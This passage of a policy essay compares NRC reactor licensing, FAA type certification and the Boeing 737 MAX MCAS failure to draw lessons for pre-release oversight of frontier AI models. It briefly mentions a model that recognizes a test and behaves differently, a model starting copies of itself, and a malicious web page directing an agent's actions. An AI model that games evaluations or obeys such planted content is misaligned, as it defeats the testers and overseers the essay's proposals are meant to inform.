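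Atomic Insights' blog post *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators* put the pre-application work at 43,000 hours of staff time and more than $11 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2018) put its cost at $12 million, and reported that NuScale had paid $29 million in the first 14 months of the formal review and expected a total of $55 million to $65 million. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million developing the information it needed for the application, though it would have needed much of that information to design a reactor anyway. Utility Dive reported that the Department of Energy awarded NuScale $40 million in shared funding.

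The final rule certifies NuScale reactor modules that each produce 50 megawatts of electricity, but nobody has built that design. By the time the rule appeared, NuScale had already asked the NRC to approve a 77-megawatt version, which it now sells.

### How review changed the AP1000

NuScale had to finish its design during the review, whereas Westinghouse had to change part of the AP1000, a large reactor whose design the NRC had already certified. The AP1000's shield building, a thick cylindrical structure around the steel containment vessel, protects the reactor from storms and flying debris and holds up a very large tank of water that cools the containment in an emergency.

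The NRC certified the AP1000 in January 2006. Westinghouse later applied to amend the certification for a design that replaced much of the shield building's reinforced concrete wall with factory-made modules, each made of concrete between two steel plates. In October 2009 the NRC staff told Westinghouse that it had not shown the building would withstand loads such as a severe earthquake. Westinghouse strengthened the design and ran more tests. The staff accepted the result, although one of their structural engineers, John Ma, formally objected that part of the wall was too brittle. The Commission approved the amended design in December 2011 and licensed the two AP1000 units at Vogtle two months later.

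Early review let the engineers make these changes on paper, before anyone had built the new wall in Georgia. Altering a finished shield building would have been extremely expensive. The argument continued after certification, though, because the company wanted to change what the certificate covered.

### Faster reviews since 2024

NuScale's 77-megawatt design can be compared fairly directly with its first design. The company applied for a standard design approval at the end of 2022. The NRC accepted the application for full review in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. The formal review took about 22 months, compared with about 41 for the first design. The staff already knew the technology well, so the first review in effect served as pre-application engagement for the second. A standard design approval also needs no rulemaking, a step that had added more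 than two years to the first design's certification.

TerraPower started sending the NRC plans and topical reports on its newer, sodium-cooled design about three years before it applied for a permit to build the reactor in Wyoming, in March 2024. The staff planned a 27-month review but completed the safety evaluation in about 18 months, in December 2025. The early engagement probably helped, but so did the type of application, since a construction permit requires only a preliminary design. The NRC will examine the final design when TerraPower applies to operate the plant. The agency was also under growing political pressure to move faster.

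Congress started that push with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which told the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants and for companies still in pre-application. From October 2025 both groups paid $148 an hour instead of $318. For some applications that use a certified design at an existing nuclear site, the act set a 25-month limit on the whole process.

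In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors. He also ordered a sweeping revision of the agency's regulations and limited the advisory committee to the minimum role required by law, with a focus on novel issues. The following month he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Supporters see the deadlines as a remedy for an agency that too often took as long as it wanted. But the deadlines could also encourage reviewers to leave difficult questions for later, as they did with NuScale's steam generators, or to stop asking them.

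The third change is a new licensing route, Part 53, which the NRC released in March 2026. The two older routes grew out of rules for water-cooled reactors, so a company with a different coolant had to ask for many exemptions. Part 53 lets companies base their case on the risks of their own design instead. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Thorium Atomics, a Toronto company with a helium-cooled design, has begun pre-application work under Part 53 and is still writing its engagement plan. The NRC is also trying out a generative AI tool in its review of an application for a uranium enrichment plant.

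These reviews are faster than the older ones, but inspectors won't find out whether the shorter reviews missed anything until operators build the plants.

### Did review stifle the industry?

Opponents of AI licensing often point to nuclear power, where few companies have finished new reactors in the United States since the 1990s. If slow approval is the reason, copying the NRC would be a serious mistake.

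There is evidence for the charge. NRC staff acknowledged in their NuScale report that most reviews since the 1990s had either run past their schedule or taken a great deal of staff time. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in 2018 that reviewers of NuScale and of a Korean design had demanded more information than they needed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) concluded that the agency could not handle many applications at once without major changes to its process. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, new NRC requirements raised the cost of plants that utilities were already building.

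But the largest recent overruns came after the NRC had approved the project. Georgia Power and its partners applied for the Vogtle licenses in March 2008 and received them in February 2012. They expected to start the two reactors in 2016 and 2017, but started them in 2023 and 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Suppliers delivered modules late and with defects, engineers were still completing detailed designs during construction, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Some design changes also needed NRC approval, so regulation contributed to the delay. But four years of licensing cannot explain why construction took more than twice that long. French-designed reactors at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, under different regulators, each ran more than a decade late.

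The rising price of its power was another reason NuScale's first planned project failed. A group of municipal utilities in Utah intended to buy power from a NuScale plant in Idaho, but cancelled the project in November 2023 after the estimated price rose that year from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The NRC's *SMR Pre-Application Activities* lists the project's application as withdrawn.

Economic conditions had ended many earlier projects too. In the late 1970s and 1980s, utilities cancelled dozens of reactor orders because electricity use grew more slowly than forecast and high interest rates made long construction projects very expensive.

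The length of a review depends on the applicant as well as the NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) lists the applicant's readiness, contested hearings and the rules themselves among the factors. But review times understate the burden of regulation, because they leave out companies that never applied or that stayed with familiar water-cooled designs to avoid a long argument. Requirements can also make a plant more expensive to build even when the NRC approves it quickly. The evidence suggests that review was a heavy burden for small companies with unusual designs but a minor cause of the overruns at large plants.

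The delay matters more for frontier AI. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so a three-year review is a small part of its life. An AI developer may release several models in the time NuScale waited for its rule.

### A file opened before training

An AI agency could not wait for a complete design, but it could borrow the pre-application file. A developer would open one before a large training run and update it at agreed points. At the start, the file could contain:

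- how much computing power the developer plans to use, when training starts and ends, and how it will protect the weights;
- what kinds of data it will filter out, such as detailed material on dangerous viruses;
- its forecast of the model's abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and the earlier models on which it bases the forecast;
- which tests it will run on which checkpoints, and what results would make it stop, add safeguards or call the government;
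- who will be able to use the model inside the company before the tests are finished;
- where existing tests do not fit, in the spirit of NuScale's 2012 letter to the NRC.

Developers had to report some of this under the 2023 executive order, but the forecasts and stopping points would be new. The file would also give government testers several months to hire specialists and build tests. At present, they may get only the 30 days before trusted partners receive the model.

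The file could not contain measurements of the finished model. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core will behave before they build it, and then test the calculation. AI developers can forecast a model's general performance fairly well, but Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. An agency that relied on the forecast would be approving a model before it existed and could be tested for those capabilities.

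The agency could instead approve methods, as the NRC does with topical reports. A developer might submit its test for hacking ability, the classifier it uses to block requests about biological weapons, or its system for storing weights. If the agency accepted the method, the developer could use it for the next three models without justifying it again. The reviews would have to take weeks, since a two-year review would outlast the models it covered. The approvals would also need short expiry dates and would have to state what the method was valid for. NuScale's computer model was adequate for many accidents but not validated for oscillating flow. A hacking test that works on today's model may likewise fail on a later one that recognizes the test and behaves differently.

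Certifying a frontier AI model once would work badly. The NRC's certificate is valuable because utilities can build the same reactor design for 15 years, and NuScale's first certificate lost much of that value when the company moved on to another version. Frontier developers replace their models within months and change safeguards in between, so few customers would still be using a model by the time an agency had written a rule for it.

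A frontier AI developer would get less from early engagement than a reactor company does. NuScale wanted assurance that the NRC would not reopen settled questions, because its investors and customers needed to know that somebody could build the plant. An AI developer can already release its model, so under today's voluntary scheme it would mostly gain a quicker start to testing and fewer surprises close to launch.

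Under a law that let officials stop a release, a developer would gain more, because the agency could promise not to add new tests in the final weeks if the developer had followed those in its file. The promise would not hold if the model turned out much more capable than forecast or new evidence of danger appeared. The NRC treats an approved topical report the same way, and the approval stands only while the design stays within the report's terms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an emergency suspension could also take the file to the hearing as evidence of what it had told the government and when. The same file would be used against a developer that had left out an awkward result, which gives developers a reason to report their results honestly.

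## Agreeing the rules while the design evolves: aircraft certification

A company usually applies to the FAA for approval of a new aircraft before its engineers have finished designing it. Early on, the company and the FAA agree which rules the finished aircraft must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. An aircraft maker gets this assurance for the whole design as a normal part of the process, whereas a reactor developer can get some of it from the NRC before applying, one topical report at a time.

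That process is type certification. Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations governs it, and the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), an order to the agency's staff, describes how they carry it out.

### From application to certificate

FAA staff encourage companies to brief them on a design before applying. But they commit their full resources only after the company files an application with a drawing of the aircraft from three sides, some basic data and a certification plan. In the plan, the company describes the design, proposes the rules that should apply, and lists its tests, test aircraft and schedule. If the aircraft is complex, staff accept gaps in the plan, which the company fills as the design settles. Staff can reject the application if the plan suggests that the company does not understand how much work lies ahead.

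The FAA then forms a team of engineers, test pilots, manufacturing inspectors and specialists in airline operations and maintenance. One of the team's first jobs is to settle the certification basis, the list of rules that this design must meet, with the dated version of each. Section 21.17, *Designation of applicable regulations*, in the government's online eCFR, normally ties the list to the rules in force on the day the company applied. If the FAA tightens a rule two years into the project, the company can generally keep working to the old one. After the two sides agree on the list, the FAA does not apply new policy to the project either, except where it has already ordered other manufacturers to correct the same unsafe feature. The protection lasts five years for an airliner and three for most other aircraft, unless the FAA allows longer at the start. A company that overruns may have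 to meet newer rules.

Sometimes a design cannot meet a rule as written. If other features make up for the shortfall, staff can find that the design provides an equivalent level of safety. Otherwise the company can petition for an exemption, which must benefit the public without reducing safety.

When the FAA and the company disagree, or nobody is sure how a rule applies, FAA staff open an issue paper. It sets out the question, each side's position and, eventually, the answer. The project manager collects these papers in an issues book and sends copies to the company and the FAA team. Issue papers may contain trade secrets, so they stay private, but anyone can read the certification basis and the memorandum behind each finding of equivalent safety.

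For each rule, the company and the FAA also agree on a means of compliance, which is the kind of evidence the FAA will accept. For example, a large airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for three seconds, without failing. A manufacturer can show this by bending a complete wing in a test rig. It can rely on calculation alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. The FAA approves the resulting data but keeps no list of approved computer programs, so a company has to show each time that its results are valid.

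Before an official test, the company writes a step-by-step procedure with pass and fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. The company then checks that every test part matches the drawings and signs a statement confirming this. FAA inspectors repeat the check on the parts most likely to affect the result. Without these checks, known as conformity inspection, a part could pass the test even though it differs from the ones the factory will make.

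Flight testing follows a similar order. The company flies the aircraft first, under an experimental permit, and reports the results it wants the FAA to count. FAA staff study the report and choose which tests their own pilots will repeat. They then issue a type inspection authorization, which opens the official inspections and flights. The company must use its reports to convince the FAA of the "overwhelming likelihood" that the design meets each rule. The FAA must also find no feature that makes the aircraft unsafe, even one that no rule mentions. If the design satisfies both conditions, the company is entitled to its certificate.

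| Step | What the FAA sees | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Before application | A briefing on the design, its novel features and its main suppliers | How much to tell, and when to apply |
| Application | A drawing, basic data and the certification plan | The design |
| Certification basis | The proposed rules and the arguments over doubtful ones | The first draft of the list |
| Means of compliance | The planned test, calculation or inspection for each rule | The choice of method, if the FAA accepts it |
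| Ground tests | Test plans, selected parts and the most important tests | Checking every part and running the tests |
| Company flight tests | A report of the results offered as evidence | The flying, including all purely experimental flights |
| FAA flight tests | The aircraft itself, with FAA pilots at the controls | Correcting whatever they find |
| Certificate | Compliance reports, and any other design data it asks for | Proving the case |

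Results from a company's research and development flights fall outside type certification, so a manufacturer can try an idea and drop it if it fails, without entering the failure in the official record. The FAA sees the most detail about what the company claims works.

### Delegation

Because of heavy workloads, FAA employees do only "a small fraction" of this work themselves, according to the FAA's order. Most of the rest is done by designees, private individuals whom the FAA has authorized to act for it. Designated engineering representatives approve technical data, and designated airworthiness representatives inspect parts and aircraft. Some are independent consultants, but many work for the company whose design they are judging. The FAA also authorizes the largest manufacturers to have a unit of their own employees make findings on its behalf. GAO reported in 2004 that designees performed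 more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities.

A designee inside a manufacturer answers to both the company, which pays the salary, and the FAA, which sets the limits of the designee's authority and can withdraw it at any time. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress also required the FAA to approve the people whom companies appoint to these roles.

FAA staff decide early which findings to keep rather than delegate. They always write special conditions, findings of equivalent safety and issue papers themselves, and make any unusual judgments about compliance. They also keep anything that seems critical to safety, and they keep more if they have little confidence in the company or its designees. They accept some delegated findings without review and may review others. The FAA tells the company which findings it has kept, but staff should not reveal which delegated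 findings they plan to review. Designees who don't know which reports the FAA will check have a reason to do all of them properly.

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not hire enough experts to keep up with every project. An airliner raises thousands of separate compliance questions, and most are routine. A flammability test on seat fabric, for example, should give the same result whoever watches it. The people who understand a new wing best usually work for its manufacturer. Delegating routine checks also leaves FAA engineers more time for new designs, such as a flight control system that nobody has built before.

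One weakness of delegation is that an engineer who holds up a project may suffer for it at work. Over time, officials who seldom make findings may also lose the ability to judge them. The FAA allows its staff to take part in delegated work just to learn about the product, but only if that does not delay the schedule.

### Writing rules for something new

The FAA writes a special condition, a rule for one design, when that design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. Staff must describe the feature, explain why the existing rules are inadequate, and show that the new requirement neither raises nor lowers the level of safety in those rules. They may not use a special condition to make an ordinary design meet a tougher standard. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments, and it can amend the condition later if testing reveals something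 unexpected.

A special condition can spread to other designs and eventually become a general rule. In the 1980s, manufacturers began building the main structure of small airplanes from composites, such as carbon fiber set in resin. The general rules did not cover these materials, so the FAA applied special conditions to these airplanes until 1993, when it added standards for composites to the rules.

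Electric air taxis needed more than a few extra conditions. Joby Aviation, a California company, has designed an aircraft that carries a pilot and four passengers and takes off vertically on six electric propellers. The propellers then tilt forward, and the wing provides the lift. The aircraft is part helicopter and part airplane, and the rules for both were written without large battery packs in mind.

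Joby applied for a type certificate in 2018 and first agreed with the FAA on a certification basis built from the rules for small airplanes, plus special conditions. In 2022 the FAA changed its approach and treated the aircraft as a special class, powered-lift, under a different part of section 21.17. The agency would now put together a complete set of rules for this one aircraft instead of adding conditions to an existing set. It published a proposal in November 2022 and final criteria in March 2024, more than five years after Joby applied. Most of the content came from the rules for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, with new requirements where none of them fitted. The FAA required that the aircraft be capable of a controlled emergency landing after losing power, either by gliding as an airplane does, by descending with its rotors turning freely as a helicopter does, or by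 an equivalent method.

Joby kept working while it waited. The FAA lets a company proceed without a complete certification basis, as long as both sides understand that the company may have to redesign and retest. In February 2024 Joby announced that the FAA had accepted all of its certification plans, a few weeks before the agency published the final criteria the plans had to meet.

Joby divides the certification process into five stages, which do not match the phases in the FAA's order. The progress figures come from Joby itself, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*.

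| Joby's stage | What it covers | Position on October 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certification basis | Which rules apply | Complete |
| 2. Means of compliance | What evidence will count for each rule | Complete |
| 3. Certification plans | Which tests and analyses will produce the evidence | Complete |
| 4. Testing and analysis | Evidence on parts and systems | 83 percent done by Joby, 78 percent by the FAA |
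| 5. Show and verify | Evidence on the whole aircraft, including flights by FAA pilots | Under way; FAA flight tests still to come |

Joby has used delegation throughout. In AllMind's *JOBY Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a Joby executive explained how the company was building the aircraft for the FAA's flight tests. Designated engineering representatives approve the design of each relevant part, and designated airworthiness representatives inspect the part and sign it off. He said the process involved a lot of overhead and was neither fast nor easy. Joby began power-on tests of the first such aircraft in November 2025, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025).

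Progress on the fourth stage then slowed. Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026) announced that the FAA's completed portion of its work on the stage rose by 18 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025. By the end of February 2026, according to Barchart's *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification, Should You Buy the eVTOL Stock*, Joby had completed 80 percent of its work and the FAA 73 percent. Over the next eight months, Joby added three points and the FAA five. The last parts of a certification may well be the hardest, but outsiders cannot tell from a percentage what work remains.

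Joby's forecasts slipped too. Executives had expected the first of the new aircraft to fly by the end of 2025, but it flew in March 2026. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that the company still expected to start commercial flights that year. In November, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reported that training FAA pilots and more company flights would fill the first half of 2027, before the FAA's own flight tests begin. Joby has given no date for its certificate, and FAA staff are not allowed to agree to a fixed one. The US testing scheme for frontier models, by contrast, fixes the length of the government's access in advance.

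Archer Aviation, Joby's main American rival, is further behind. The FAA published separate criteria for Archer's Midnight aircraft in May 2024, so two broadly similar air taxis have two sets of rules. Ryan reported that Archer's latest permit allows piloted demonstration flights, but only from runways. By early November 2026 the company had not flown Midnight with a pilot through the change from vertical to forward flight. The FAA issued general guidance on small powered-lift aircraft in 2025, and later applicants should need less custom rule-writing.

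### Does frontier AI need an FAA?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the best analogy for regulating AI was to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He wanted governments to require rigorous testing and auditing of frontier models, and the release of unsafe ones "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, called the proposal an FAA-style testing regime.

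The label fits the testing better than it fits the power to stop a release. Of Amodei's three examples, new airliners and drugs need federal approval under US law before they go into service or on sale. Carmakers instead certify that their cars meet federal standards, and regulators can test the cars afterwards and order a recall. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the system for cars, because a developer could release a model unless a court stopped it.

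This matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Joby has done most of its testing but still cannot run a routine air taxi service, because the FAA has not yet found that the design complies. The company lost $211.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it has a strong incentive to finish the evidence quickly. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that a model was dangerous, so a model with ambiguous test results would probably stay on sale. Mandatory tests and fines would push developers to produce evidence, but uncertainty would still favor them, unlike aircraft manufacturers.

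There is a good reason not to simply copy the FAA's starting point, a ban until certification. Aircraft manufacturers can live with the ban because they know what will lift it. The federal government has regulated aircraft safety since the 1920s, and officials added many of the rules after accidents showed what was missing. An AI developer that applied for a certificate tomorrow would find no comparable rules. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that OpenAI's rival plan depended on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly do not exist yet. Anthropic's proposal has the same problem. The company names four catastrophic risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), but someone still has to decide how much ability in each is too much. Anthropic suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter touch and adapt as the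 evaluators matured. A licensing agency without agreed pass marks would have to approve almost everything or refuse on instinct, and a developer it refused would have a strong case in court.

Special conditions do not get around this, because they take their level of safety from the existing rules. The FAA could ask whether Joby's aircraft was as safe as a small airplane or a helicopter because it had already decided how safe those had to be. An AI agency could require a new model to be no more dangerous than one already on sale, which testers could at least measure. But the comparison would be of little use if the older model was itself too dangerous. If the agency tolerated a small increase in danger with each generation, the increases would also add up.

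Delegation transfers badly to frontier AI for a related reason. The FAA excludes "new standards that are developing an experience base" from the areas it is willing to delegate fully, and nearly every standard for frontier AI is new. By this test, government staff should make most of the early findings themselves, even though much of the expertise is inside the companies that train the models. They should delegate routine findings to company engineers as they learn which tests are reliable. The practice of not telling companies which delegated findings will get a second look could start at once, and it would work for outside evaluators as well as company employees.

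The per-project agreement carries over best to frontier AI because it doesn't need a complete body of rules. A pre-training file based on the NRC's approach would already list the tests and stopping points. Following the FAA's practice would also fix the version of each test and limit changes to the list to cases where the agency found a danger serious enough to require changes from other developers too. Issue papers would record disputes, so that a new official could see why the two sides had accepted a weak test in an earlier round.

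The agency could also write conditions for new abilities, provided it did so quickly. Suppose it emerges halfway through training that a model can work unsupervised for days, but every agreed test lasts an hour. Staff would describe the new ability, explain why the existing tests miss it, and add a longer test for that model. They would publish as much of the condition as they safely could and apply it to the next developer whose model had the same ability. After several models, they would know whether to make the test a general rule. The FAA took about a decade to do this for composites and more than five years to settle Joby's criteria, but an AI agency would need to do it in weeks. It might therefore have to take public comments after the condition was in force.

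Critics will say that any such system protects the companies already in the lead, and Axios expected Anthropic to face that accusation. Aviation offers some support for this criticism. Joby held $2.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and was still waiting for its certificate, and few start-ups could afford to wait that long. Size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal would exempt smaller AI developers, at least until one of them trained a model as capable as the leaders'.

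## Keeping the reviewer's picture current: the Boeing 737 MAX

Certification works only if the FAA knows which design it is judging. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the agency lost track of changes to one piece of flight control software. Boeing made the software much more powerful during flight testing, but the safety assessment still described the earlier version. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

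### What the software did

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them farther forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust could push the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test maneuver that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

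Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches, but MCAS could then activate again.

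The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes both accidents. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault and landed safely because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times before an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

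### How its authority grew

At first MCAS worked only at high speed, where a small stabilizer movement has a large effect, and it could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

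The larger movement made a slow response more dangerous. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move just over one degree in that time. A full low-speed activation took just over nine seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

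After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traced the software through the lettered revisions of its requirements:

- Revision C contained values only for high speeds. Boeing analyzed the possible failures of this version.
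- Revision D added the low-speed values during flight testing.
- Revision E was in force when the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the aircraft's balance after each, which the crews who died were unable to do.

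### What reached the FAA

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it new. But the committee's staff objected to how Boeing had presented it. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, emphasizing that MCAS was a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer on earlier 737s.

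The paperwork made the change hard to follow. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and none gave a full description of MCAS. Boeing did not update its certification plans to cover low-speed use. The FAA received hazard information only at type inspection authorization, when official flight testing begins, too late to influence the design. Even then it received only a summary, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

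The rules for modified aircraft left another gap in the FAA's review. The FAA examines the parts that a manufacturer has changed and the parts those changes affect. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not cover them. But MCAS now depended on the sensors, so a bad reading that had once been a nuisance could move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine the parts that affect the changed ones.

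Few government engineers were in a position to notice. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that made findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA initially let that unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff at first, but later delegated those too.

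The FAA's pilot training specialists knew even less. Within hours of the managers' decision to expand MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual. It told the agency that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the expansion until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the expansion and the request.

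The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the expansion, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Those engineers and officials needed the information to make their decisions.

### Delegation, staffing, fragments or deceit

The investigators agree on most of these events but put the main blame in different places.

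The Joint Authorities Technical Review concentrated on the process. It held that heavy delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the FAA stays engaged and supervises the work. On the MAX, too few experienced FAA staff took part, and separate groups each received only fragments of information about MCAS. The team believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have opened an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

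The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher on both organizations. It blamed Boeing for production pressure, faulty assumptions and concealment, and the FAA for delegating too much and for managers who sided with the company against the agency's own experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. One such employee had asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

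The Justice Department brought a narrower case, charging Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS's low-speed use. The department found that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only person the department prosecuted, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. A federal judge dismissed the case against Boeing in 2025 at the department's request.

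Forkner's messages suggest that he at first misled the FAA without knowing it. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS run at low speed in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He dealt with the FAA on training, yet he had apparently missed the change for months. Even if Boeing had then corrected the record, the FAA would have approved the manual based on an outdated description.

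More government engineers would have helped, but any who relied on the safety assessment would still have been studying the weaker version. Concealment explains why the training officials remained uninformed. The outdated assessment was the more basic failure, because it could have happened at an honest company that misjudged which of its changes mattered.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It requires a company seeking to certify an airliner to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that operates critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The company must also submit a safety assessment of the system. It cannot meet these requirements by showing the material only to its own employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

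This duty continues after the first submission. A manufacturer must report any new information or change to the design or analysis that would materially alter what it has already told the FAA. The agency must also set milestones during each project to check whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. Such a milestone would have required FAA staff to ask about MCAS again after its expansion. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of an airliner.

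The act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond, such as the four-second assumption behind MCAS. Congress also ordered an expert panel to examine the manufacturers' units that do delegated work. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit to reduce interference but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

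### Six years of harder reviews

In May 2021, less than a year after the act became law, the FAA refused to open official flight testing of the 777X, Boeing's new long-haul airliner. It cited inadequate safety data and an uncommanded movement of the nose during a company test flight, and did not open the testing until July 2024. With the MAX, the FAA had let official flight testing start before it had received all the hazard information.

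The smallest MAX, the 737-7, received the same scrutiny. An FAA manager told Boeing in September 2022 that the agency had accepted just under 10 percent of the company's safety assessments. The FAA later complained of missing information about how pilots were expected to respond to catastrophic failures. Werner (2026), in *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade*, reported the 737-7's approval in August 2026.

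The largest MAX, the 737-10, followed on October 20, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). It was the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements. Boeing said the work involved nearly 1,000 test flights, many hours of meetings with FAA officials, and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA certificate | Time between |
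|---|---|---|---|
| 737-8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | About 1 year |
| 737-9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | Less than 1 year |
| 737-7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | More than 8 years |
| 737-10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | More than 5 years |
| 777X | January 2020 | None by the end of October 2026 | More than 6 years so far |

The table overstates how much time the reform added, because the 20-month grounding, the pandemic and Boeing's engineering troubles also caused delays. The 737-7 was delayed partly because its engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine housing. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption, then withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* attributed the 737-10's long delay to both the stricter law and the FAA's suspicion of Boeing after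 the crashes.

Congress also relaxed one of its own requirements. The 2020 act gave manufacturers two years before newly certified aircraft would need a modern system for alerting crews to faults. In 2022 Congress exempted the 737-7 and 737-10, in return for improvements to the angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives October 2029 as the deadline for updating existing MAX aircraft.

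The FAA now receives fuller safety assessments and checks the assumptions about pilots itself. It is harder to tell whether FAA engineers understand the aircraft better. The original MAX certification also produced many long documents, and their volume helped hide MCAS.

### When a model changes after the test

The MAX case suggests that testers in any pre-release review of frontier AI should be able to name the version they examined, list what the developer has changed since, and show that they learned of each change in time to test it. Otherwise, their results describe an earlier model.

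Suppose government testers receive a checkpoint 30 days before trusted partners do, and measure how well it can hack in an hour of unsupervised work. Two weeks later, the developer trains it further so that it can work unsupervised for a day, and lets it start copies of itself, but doesn't change the model's name. The testers' report is still accurate about the checkpoint, but readers can learn little from it about how well the product can hack.

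Unchanged parts can become dangerous too, as Boeing's sensors did. A tool for reading web pages does limited harm while the model only summarizes the pages for a user. If the developer later lets the model send emails and run programs based on what it reads, a malicious page can direct those actions. A review of only the new permissions would leave out the old tool.

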